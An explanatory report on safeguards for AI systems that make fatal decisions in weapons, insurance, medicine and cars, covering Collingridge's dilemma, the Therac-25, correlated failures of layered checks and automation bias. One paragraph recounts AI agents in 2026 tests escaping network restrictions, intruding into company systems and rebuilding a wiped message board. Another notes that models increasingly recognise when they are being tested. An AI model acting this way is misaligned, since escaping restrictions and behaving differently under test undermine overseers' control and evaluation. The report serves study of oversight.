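# Can AI be kept within human-set limits after wide deployment? Safeguards against fatal decisions in weapons, medicine and commerce

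## What does it mean to keep AI within human-set limits, and why does timing matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help make decisions that can kill people. Armed forces use them to find targets, health insurers to help decide which care to pay for, and driverless cars to get through every junction. Keeping AI within human-set limits means setting rules for what a system may decide or do, and ensuring that it follows them while it runs. Part of the problem long predates AI, because societies have often noticed a technology's dangers only after coming to rely on it. Scholars of technology policy have debated for decades how much anyone can still change at that point.

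### A drone, an insurer and a car

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, where the drone chose what to hit, for instance propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. This account comes from one side of the war, but it is based on wreckage, which included cameras and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna through which anyone could have steered the drones. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that similarly chose its own target, relying on a map that people had drawn.

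It is harder to see from outside what an insurer's algorithm decides. UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, has been in court since November 2023 over nH Predict, an algorithm connected with older patients' care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that the company used it to refuse care that patients needed. They also allege that more than 90 per cent of refusals were overturned on appeal, as Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. That figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it is not the algorithm's error rate. Such an algorithm might only forecast how much care a patient will need, leaving an employee to decide what to pay for, or the employee might pass the forecast on as the decision. The case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the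 UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. That information may show which happened at UnitedHealth.

When a driverless car nears a pedestrian crossing where somebody is standing at the kerb, its software decides, without human involvement, whether the shape is a person, whether that person is about to step out, and whether to brake. People made their decisions months earlier, when the operating company chose the streets, hours and weather in which the car may drive (its operating envelope) and engineers chose how much doubt should make it brake.

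### Limits, safeguards and the place of the person

A limit is a rule people set on what an AI system may decide or do. It might forbid strikes outside a given area, or refusals of care without a doctor's review. The rule needs a safeguard, which is a technical or organisational measure that makes the limit hold in practice, such as a lock that keeps a warhead unarmed outside the permitted area or giving a doctor enough time to read the patient's file. A limit is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and has the power to stop or punish it. Many limits are not enforceable in this sense. An army can order its drones to attack only military objects, but if a drone hits propane tanks, sends no data back and destroys itself on impact, even its own commanders may never learn what it identified the tanks as.

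A fatal decision is one that can cause a death, whether or not anyone intends it, such as refusing care or failing to brake. "Lethal decision" is a narrower term for a decision to use force with the aim of killing. The difference affects what a safeguard has to do. A car company wants no deaths, so its safeguard can stop the car whenever the situation is unclear, but an army wants some of its strikes to kill, so its safeguard has to distinguish permitted strikes from the rest.

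There are three levels of human control over such a decision. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", the system cannot act until a person agrees. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can intervene. Under full autonomy, it acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because she is busy or the radio link is down, a system that needs approval waits, while a supervised system goes ahead. Approval therefore looks safest, though people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes can weaken it.

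These labels fit single decisions better than whole machines. A person chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but the choice of what to hit there was fully autonomous. One person may call the whole drone "human-controlled" while another calls it "autonomous", which is one reason arguments about such weapons so often remain unresolved.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why limits tend to come late. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge's dilemma is that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma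 of control*. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. Those same steps make it hard to change. Collingridge's own example was the car. As the philosopher Marvin Croy retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), anyone could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see the damage, change was hard.

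With AI, the period when limits are easy to set can be very short. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached a hundred million users in less than two months. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* cites this as a sign of how little time now separates research from use. Few legislatures could hold a hearing on a product in that time, let alone pass a law.

Collingridge thought people could cope with the dilemma by making decisions that they can correct. He had little faith in better forecasting. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake and repair its damage quickly and cheaply, and when that damage is small. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and avoiding projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His case studies included nuclear power,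 system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. Large, inflexible technologies like these can be cheap to run, but they are slow and expensive to put right if the original decision was wrong.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that a developer who cannot predict anything cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that fumes would matter. Money spent preparing for mistakes that turn out to be trivial is wasted. Croy concludes that the advice works only where people can predict at least roughly how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks they often can, since the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

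For fatal decisions that condition seems to hold. Nobody knows how often a targeting program will err or what will cause the errors, but the worst error is easy to foresee, and that is enough to justify considerable spending. Collingridge's definition of a correctable mistake is harder to satisfy, because it requires the damage to be small and repairable, and a death is neither. People can still correct the standing decision to let a system act, such as which streets a car may use, which refusals the software may prepare, or whether a drone may hunt for targets at all. Fatal decisions therefore need a safeguard that blocks the single wrong act beforehand, and an owner or regulator who can alter or withdraw the system once the first deaths reveal a pattern. Just Security compares late correction to shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted. The comparison is fair for the people already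 harmed, but late correction is still worthwhile for those the same system would have harmed later.

### What wide use does to control

Collingridge calls the later stage entrenchment. AI becomes entrenched in several ways, most plainly through copying. Software costs next to nothing to duplicate, and every copy repeats the same mistakes, so a flaw in a claims-review program harms patients at every insurer that has installed it, not only those whose files one careless reviewer handles. Organisations also lose track of copies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found AI agents (programs that carry out standing instructions by themselves) running that nobody had approved. Only one in five had a process for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues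 treat it as rough.

Better numbers are scarce, especially for machines that can hurt someone. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, reports 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2024, but warns against reading this as a measure of AI. The statistics do not record which robots run on general AI models or which tasks they have taken over. Hardware is also hard to track. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, points out that the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and that buyers can get Nvidia's device through resale markets although it is not on sale in Russia. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

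Organisations also come to depend on a system. Croy traces entrenchment to interdependence, because changing one developed technology means changing many others that have grown up around it. A hospital that has arranged its staffing, booking and insurance contracts around a piece of software cannot simply switch it off. People who stop doing a task also get worse at it, and the next generation may never learn it. In Collingridge's terms, the human way of doing the work is one of the options to keep open, but it is lost without anyone deciding to give it up. After some years, no competent person is left to take over from the machine, so switching it off becomes dangerous.

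Money adds to the pressure to move quickly. The Information, a technology news site, estimates that the AI company Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this figure to show how much capital now depends on speed. They argue that a company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer. Collingridge had seen competition work this way in other industries, where rivals who all imagined the same future competed to reach it first and stopped looking at alternatives. He also worried about experts with a stake in the technology. Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Just Security finds the same problem in AI, where those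 with the most leverage to regulate have the least interest in doing so.

Late control is still possible, but delay makes it harder. Liu offers a way to measure that delay, which includes the time until public authorities can see a system's use and effects, and the time from a verified warning to a substantive response. Liu writes mainly about robots and jobs, but the standard for a substantive response also applies well to deaths. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory review or delivers funded help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

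### Being able to stop a system, and being placed to do it

An AI system may have a working off switch that nobody is in a position to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore separate technical control from institutional control. Technical control means the system is engineered so that people can monitor, constrain or stop it. Institutional control means identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the remedies they propose, but the distinction is useful regardless of the merits of those remedies.

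A doctor who reviews an insurer's automated refusals, for example, can easily overrule the software in a technical sense, but she needs information, authority, independence and time to review them properly. She needs to know how often the software's earlier refusals were overturned on appeal. She also needs the right to approve care without asking a manager who wants to cut costs, a salary that does not depend on the number of refusals, and more than two minutes for each file. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that an overseer without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because her presence makes the decision look legitimate.

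Both sorts of control failed in an incident at OpenAI in 2026, which Rosenbacke and colleagues recount from a report by a United Nations scientific panel. Technical control failed between May and July, when agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. The other sort of control failed because engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until after an audit in July, so for those two months the people with the power to act didn't know they needed to.

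Two months is a long time for a computer network, but it is no use to someone on a pedestrian crossing. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if people can prevent or constrain it before the point of no return. If the investigators are right about the missing antennas, that point came at launch in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody could call the drones back afterwards. Any check on what they might attack had to be in the software already or be made by whoever decided to send them.

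## What would a safeguard against a fatal decision consist of?

Most fatal decisions leave almost as little time for correction as the drone launch in Zaporizhzhia did. Engineers therefore put several layers of protection between the decision and the person it could kill, an approach they call defence in depth. A person then dies only if every layer fails on the same occasion. How often that happens depends mostly on whether the layers share a weakness.

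### Limits inside the model and around it

Developers can train a model to stay within a limit by rewarding it for avoiding certain acts. They can also enforce the limit with a separate mechanism that blocks those acts whatever the model outputs.

A trained limit makes the forbidden act rarer in situations like those the developers trained on, but does not rule it out. No line of code contains the rule, and nobody can list in advance the unusual inputs on which it will fail. People have repeatedly bypassed trained limits, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found no method that could reliably prevent "even overtly unsafe outputs". Testing before release helps less than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the report's next edition that models now more often distinguish a test from real use,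 so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until release.

A limit outside the model doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A valve that cannot open beyond a certain width limits the flow however unusual the model's inputs are, and it is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. But it is crude, because it allows the same maximum flow for a child as for an adult. A well-trained model may respond sensibly to a danger that nobody thought to list, so it makes sense to use both, and to rely on the outside limit wherever a single error could kill.

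Placing a safeguard outside the model is not enough by itself, because the safeguard may be a second statistical limit. Companies also screen what goes into and comes out of their models, but CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2* explains that these filters are often simple AI models themselves.

### Seven layers around a morphine pump

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set how fast a pump gives morphine to patients after surgery. Too much morphine stops a patient's breathing, so setting the rate too high can be a fatal decision.

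The hospital could begin with a list of forbidden actions, such as exceeding a maximum hourly dose or giving morphine to anyone with a recorded allergy. Such a list stops the errors its writers foresaw, regardless of how the model arrived at them. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would add every decision that is very hard to reverse, including the use of force, and reserve those decisions for people. Their argument is purely theoretical, but it has a practical advantage, since nobody would have to prove the model right in all circumstances. Lists fail when something happens that their writers did not foresee. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules that screen the actions of AI agents before a computer carries them out. The rules missed roughly one in seven dangerous actions overall, but more than half in a field they were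 not written for.

The second layer is an operating envelope, which limits the system to certain conditions, such as adults on wards where a nurse checks on them every hour. It keeps the system away from patients unlike those in its trials. But conditions can change after the system has started. A patient's kidneys may begin to fail on the second night, so that the drug's by-products build up in the blood, while every entry on the admission form still fits the envelope. Managers are also tempted to widen an envelope, since each extension brings in more patients at little cost.

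An interlock comes next, between the decision and the patient. The pump might have a mechanical limit on its flow that the software cannot override. This protects against excessive flow whatever the cause, including bugs nobody foresaw. But an interlock measures only one thing. If a pharmacist fills the syringe at ten times the usual strength and labels it wrongly, the pump delivers a lethal dose without exceeding its limit. Staff may also disable an interlock that interrupts their work too often.

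The pump could wait for a nurse to authorise a large increase in the dose, and for two nurses to authorise the largest increases. People can catch errors that no rule covers, and a second person guards against carelessness or malice in the first. Authorisation fails when people agree out of habit, as they tend to when a machine is usually right, or when both nurses read the same wrong label.

While the drug is flowing, a monitor can track the patient's breathing and blood oxygen. If either falls too low, the monitor switches control of the pump from the AI system to a much simpler controller, which gives a low fixed rate or nothing. The simple controller relieves pain less well, but engineers can check everything it will ever do. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still save the patient. The right moment is hard to choose, because staff will soon ignore a monitor that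 reacts to every slipped sensor.

A stop button lets anyone at the bedside end the infusion, even for a reason its designers did not foresee. It works only if someone is there, notices the problem in time and feels entitled to press it. Some military rules for autonomous weapons also call for a way to stop an attack, which is much harder to provide when there is no radio link.

Logs and incident reports are the last safeguard. They record what the system sensed, proposed and did. After a patient has died, they can still prevent further deaths by alerting other hospitals that use the same pump, provided that somebody reads them and the manufacturer passes them on.

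The list, the interlock and both nurses all miss the mislabelled syringe because they rely on the label. The monitor might catch the error because it measures the patient instead. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how safe the pump is.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for cancer patients, built by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses. Three died from complications of the overdoses, including one who already had terminal cancer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

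The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about a hundred times the beam current, because a metal target and a filter, both mounted on a turntable, absorbed most of the beam's energy. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the basic hazard of such machines is a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, which gives the patient a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the figure.

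In March 1986 an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She was experienced and corrected the entry quickly. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a correction made during that time could reach one part of the program but not another. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she switched it on, the machine shut down, displaying a dose far below the prescription and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Such interruptions were routine (a therapist at another clinic reported about forty low-dose malfunctions on some days), so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was already trying to get up from the table when the beam came on again. His prescription was 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. According to later simulations, he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less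 than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died that May.

The Therac-20 contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, which triggered the bug, and the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Accidents rarely allow such a close comparison. The two machines differed in other respects, but the same software error killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked the hardware interlocks, and blew fuses on the Therac-20, which had them.

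Correcting the bug would not have prevented the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, which came from a different one. The program kept a count in a memory cell that could hold no number above 255. On every 256th pass the count returned to zero, and the program skipped a check of the turntable's position. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL's repairs included two safeguards that could be built without knowing which bug would come next: a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong.

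Reporting also failed. In February 1986 AECL told the hospital in Yakima, which had reported an earlier injury, that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then a patient in Georgia had sued, and AECL had investigated an accident in Ontario. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, found the fault by working with the operator and practising her keystrokes until he was fast enough to reproduce it. AECL's engineer had typed too slowly to trigger it.

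Thirty years later, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. There is more reason to keep hardware interlocks when the software is AI. One person wrote the Therac-25's program for a computer with a tiny memory, and outsiders could eventually trace each accident they understood to a few lines of code. Nobody can reliably trace a large AI model's mistakes that way.

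### When stopping is dangerous

A radiation beam is easy to make safe because switching it off stops the harm. The patient loses a few minutes and can finish the treatment another day, so designers can have the machine switch the beam off at almost any doubt about safety. The stop still has to be fast enough. The Therac-25 shut itself down in Tyler, but the overdose had taken less than a second. Leveson's rule is that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions leading to a hazard should be hard. On the Therac-25, however, an operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times, before the machine required a full reset.

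A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour can't be made safe just by switching it off. If the software cuts the power or brakes hard in the middle lane, the driver behind may hit it, and a car that halts on a railway crossing is in much greater danger than before. To stop safely, the car has to keep steering, find a gap, reach the hard shoulder and put on its warning lights, even though its main system has just proved unreliable. It therefore needs a second controller, with enough sensors, power and braking of its own to complete the stop.

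A patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes if a ventilator stops, so an interlock that cut the power whenever the AI system behaved oddly could kill the patient. The safe response to a fault is to keep the ventilator running in a simpler mode, with a fixed number of breaths a minute and a loud alarm, until somebody arrives with a hand-operated bag. Designers have to work out the safe state for each machine, and often for each situation it can be in, before they can decide what a stop mechanism should do.

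The same difficulty arises when a regulator wants to stop every copy of a product. In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The FDA allowed exceptions for patients whose need outweighed the risk, because untreated cancer also kills. Leveson and Turner write that there is no simple answer to when a regulator should forbid a device that is also saving lives.

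### Two layers that fail together

Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times should fail together once in ten thousand, if their failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* makes the same assumption in an example where several stacked techniques reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion. The mislabelled syringe shows why failures may not be independent.

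Reliability engineers have a simple way of allowing for this, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. Let p be the probability that a layer fails when somebody needs it, and let b be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to both layers. The two then fail together at a rate of about

bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause defeats both layers at once, and the second is the probability that both fail separately by chance. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 that independent layers would give. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures, although they cause only a tenth of each layer's failures.

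Reducing the weakness that layers share can therefore help more than adding another layer. A third layer with the same shared weakness lowers the joint failure rate only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Making both layers twice as reliable halves the rate, whereas with independent layers it would fall to a quarter. Reducing the shared fraction, b, from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the rate to about 0.0002, a more than fivefold improvement with no extra layer. Rausand and Lundteigen list what makes layers fail together, including the same software, staff, procedures and location. Their remedies are to separate the layers and to build them differently. In industrial practice, b usually comes from a checklist of 37 questions, which produces values between 0.5 and 10 per cent depending on the equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scoring looks rather arbitrary.

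For two AI systems checking the same thing, 10 per cent may be far too low. Yang compared pairs of safeguards on more than a thousand labelled actions. A set of fixed rules and an AI judge (a language model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to allow it) both missed the same dangerous action about as often as they would if their errors were independent. Two AI judges did so nearly five times as often as independent errors would predict, which would make b in Fleming's formula close to 50 per cent. Some of this is because certain cases are hard for any judge, but Yang could not say how much. Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat both safeguards, so both kinds of pair could do worse against an attacker.

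A second model bought from another company can still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If the trend continues, the case for using one AI model as the only check on another will weaken as both improve.

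Layers of protection can still be worth having when their failures are correlated. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, which decides whether to authorise the launch of an interceptor missile. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 versions on a million test cases and found 429 on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. Combining the versions in threes and taking a majority vote still reduced the average number of failures by about two-thirds, though the reduction would have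 been larger if the versions had failed independently. Voting does not help on inputs where most versions have misread the specification in the same way.

Leveson distrusts such probabilities when software is involved. AECL claimed after the Ontario accident that replacing a switch had made the machine at least a hundred thousand times safer, and staff in Yakima later cited that claim as a reason for not suspecting an overdose. She prefers the practice of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. Before the programme began, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. When she wrote in 2017, it had not lost one certified under the programme in 54 years. Her objection to using the formula to certify a system as safe is fair, since p and b are guesses until somebody has measured them. The objection is weaker when the formula is used to compare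 designs, because the shared term dominates over a wide range of plausible values.

### How much a clean record proves

Measuring p is difficult when failures are rare and each one is a death. If n trials pass without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. At any higher rate, at least one failure would probably have occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

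A clean record may be weak evidence of safety. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before its first accident. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a serious overdose for about one in every 170 patients.

To show that self-driving cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the actual American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. That would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent,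 the same fleet would need about 400 years.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. The first assumption fails if an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test, and the second fails if the system is updated regularly. If a company changed its driving software every four weeks, it would need nearly 18,000 cars driving around the clock to collect 300 million miles on each version before replacing it. With a smaller fleet, it would always be running a version whose death rate nobody had established.

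Starting the count from zero after every small change may waste useful evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that an analyst who has seen no failures should use all the available information, including earlier experience, instead of choosing deliberately cautious assumptions. If an update only changes how the car displays its route, the old miles should count almost in full. But somebody has to judge how much a change matters, which is hard with a retrained model because retraining for one situation can alter behaviour in others. Earlier experience can also mislead, as it did when AECL reused software routines from the Therac-20, whose record was good because its interlocks had been hiding the error.

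Companies can learn something sooner from injuries than from deaths. Americans suffered about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so roughly four million miles without an injury would show a lower rate. A fleet of a thousand cars could drive this in a week. Injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths, though, since software might avoid many small collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed. A company can also install each new version of the software in a few cars first. That limits how many people a bad update can hurt before the company withdraws it, and makes a recall of the whole fleet less likely.

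The layers outside the model also help with this problem, because they need not change when the model does. In 1986 the FDA told AECL to repeat rigorous testing every time it modified the software. No company can measure a death rate again every four weeks, but engineers can test thousands of times in an afternoon that an interlock still cuts the beam or that the backup controller still brings the car to the roadside. If they leave those parts unchanged while the model changes, evidence that the parts work accumulates from one version to the next.

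## Does requiring a person's approval prevent wrong decisions?

Laws and policies on AI require a person's approval more often than any other safeguard, although engineers cannot test a nurse or an officer as thoroughly as an interlock. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and some American states require a clinician to review insurers' denials of coverage.

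Lawmakers have good reasons to require a person's approval. Human oversight under the AI Act is meant to deal with risks that technical safeguards cannot remove (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Courts and employers can also hold a person responsible, but not software. The rule is easy to write, too, because a legislature can require a doctor's signature without knowing how the software works, and the requirement still makes sense after the next update. But none of this shows that the person catches the errors. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

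### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People with this bias follow wrong advice, and they also fail to act on a problem when the machine raises no alarm. Most of the experiments below measure only how often people follow wrong advice.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, including the errors. Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of those that broke the task's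 definitions, although the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Half of the workers had to enter a correction whenever they rejected the AI's figure. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Workers with a low opinion of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of automation bias. It shows that extra effort discourages people from correcting a machine, which matters for a doctor who must justify overruling the software but can agree with one click. But every worker saw the AI's figure, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes they would have made without it.

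A military task gave similarly mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Except in control rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it after 23 per cent of recommendations. The predicted chance of switching on an AI's advice was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent among those who knew a little, and was 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But about half of the advice was right, so many of the switches were improvements.

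Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials with such advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These rates include trials where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and by then far more people had used AI.

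Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people are more likely to distrust good advice than to follow bad advice. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so a figure of 45 per cent would mean that people rejected nearly all of it. The figure probably includes trials in which participants kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

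Letting people check the facts does not always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and let them research its answers online. Afterwards the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed either alone. They found that people had probably helped by knowing things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and their own experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

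### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootings partly to the Patriot's automatic tracking and partly to the identification system that should have distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The failures began with an error in an automated aid. People could have intervened, but established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

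An operator who follows established practice is not necessarily biased herself. Kahn and colleagues argue of AI in general that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those who wrote the procedures. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little good while they were under orders to leave the system on automatic.

People can also cause deaths by rejecting a machine's correct identification. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An interlock that prevented firing at anything the system had classed as civilian might have saved the passengers, but not the airmen killed in 2003, because in that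 case the machine's identification was wrong.

### Experts doing their own work

Many experiments on automation bias use people with no training in the task and nothing to lose by getting it wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) identifies nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have a reason to accept whatever the machine suggests. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own work, which included all four that found none.

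This is encouraging, but it rests on about a dozen studies, and experts usually have more time and fewer distractions in an experiment than at work. A doctor reviewing her two-hundredth insurance file of the day may behave more like a crowdworker than like a doctor in a study.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of judges who use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. It found no sign that judges rely on the software too much. They frequently overrode it, and in one study its influence declined over time. The first randomised trial in real courts covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the software's recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but they made about as many errors as in cases where they had no recommendation. Judges would often have made the same decision anyway, so the 70 per cent figure does not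 show that they deferred to the software.

Overruling the software did not always improve the decision. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the software, apparently because they made good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. It is unclear how far these results apply to newer AI. Most of these programs calculate a simple score from a few facts, such as age and criminal record, so a judge who has read the file has more information than the program. A reviewer is in a weaker position when the system has more information than she does and can produce arguments for its answer.

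### Losing the ability to check

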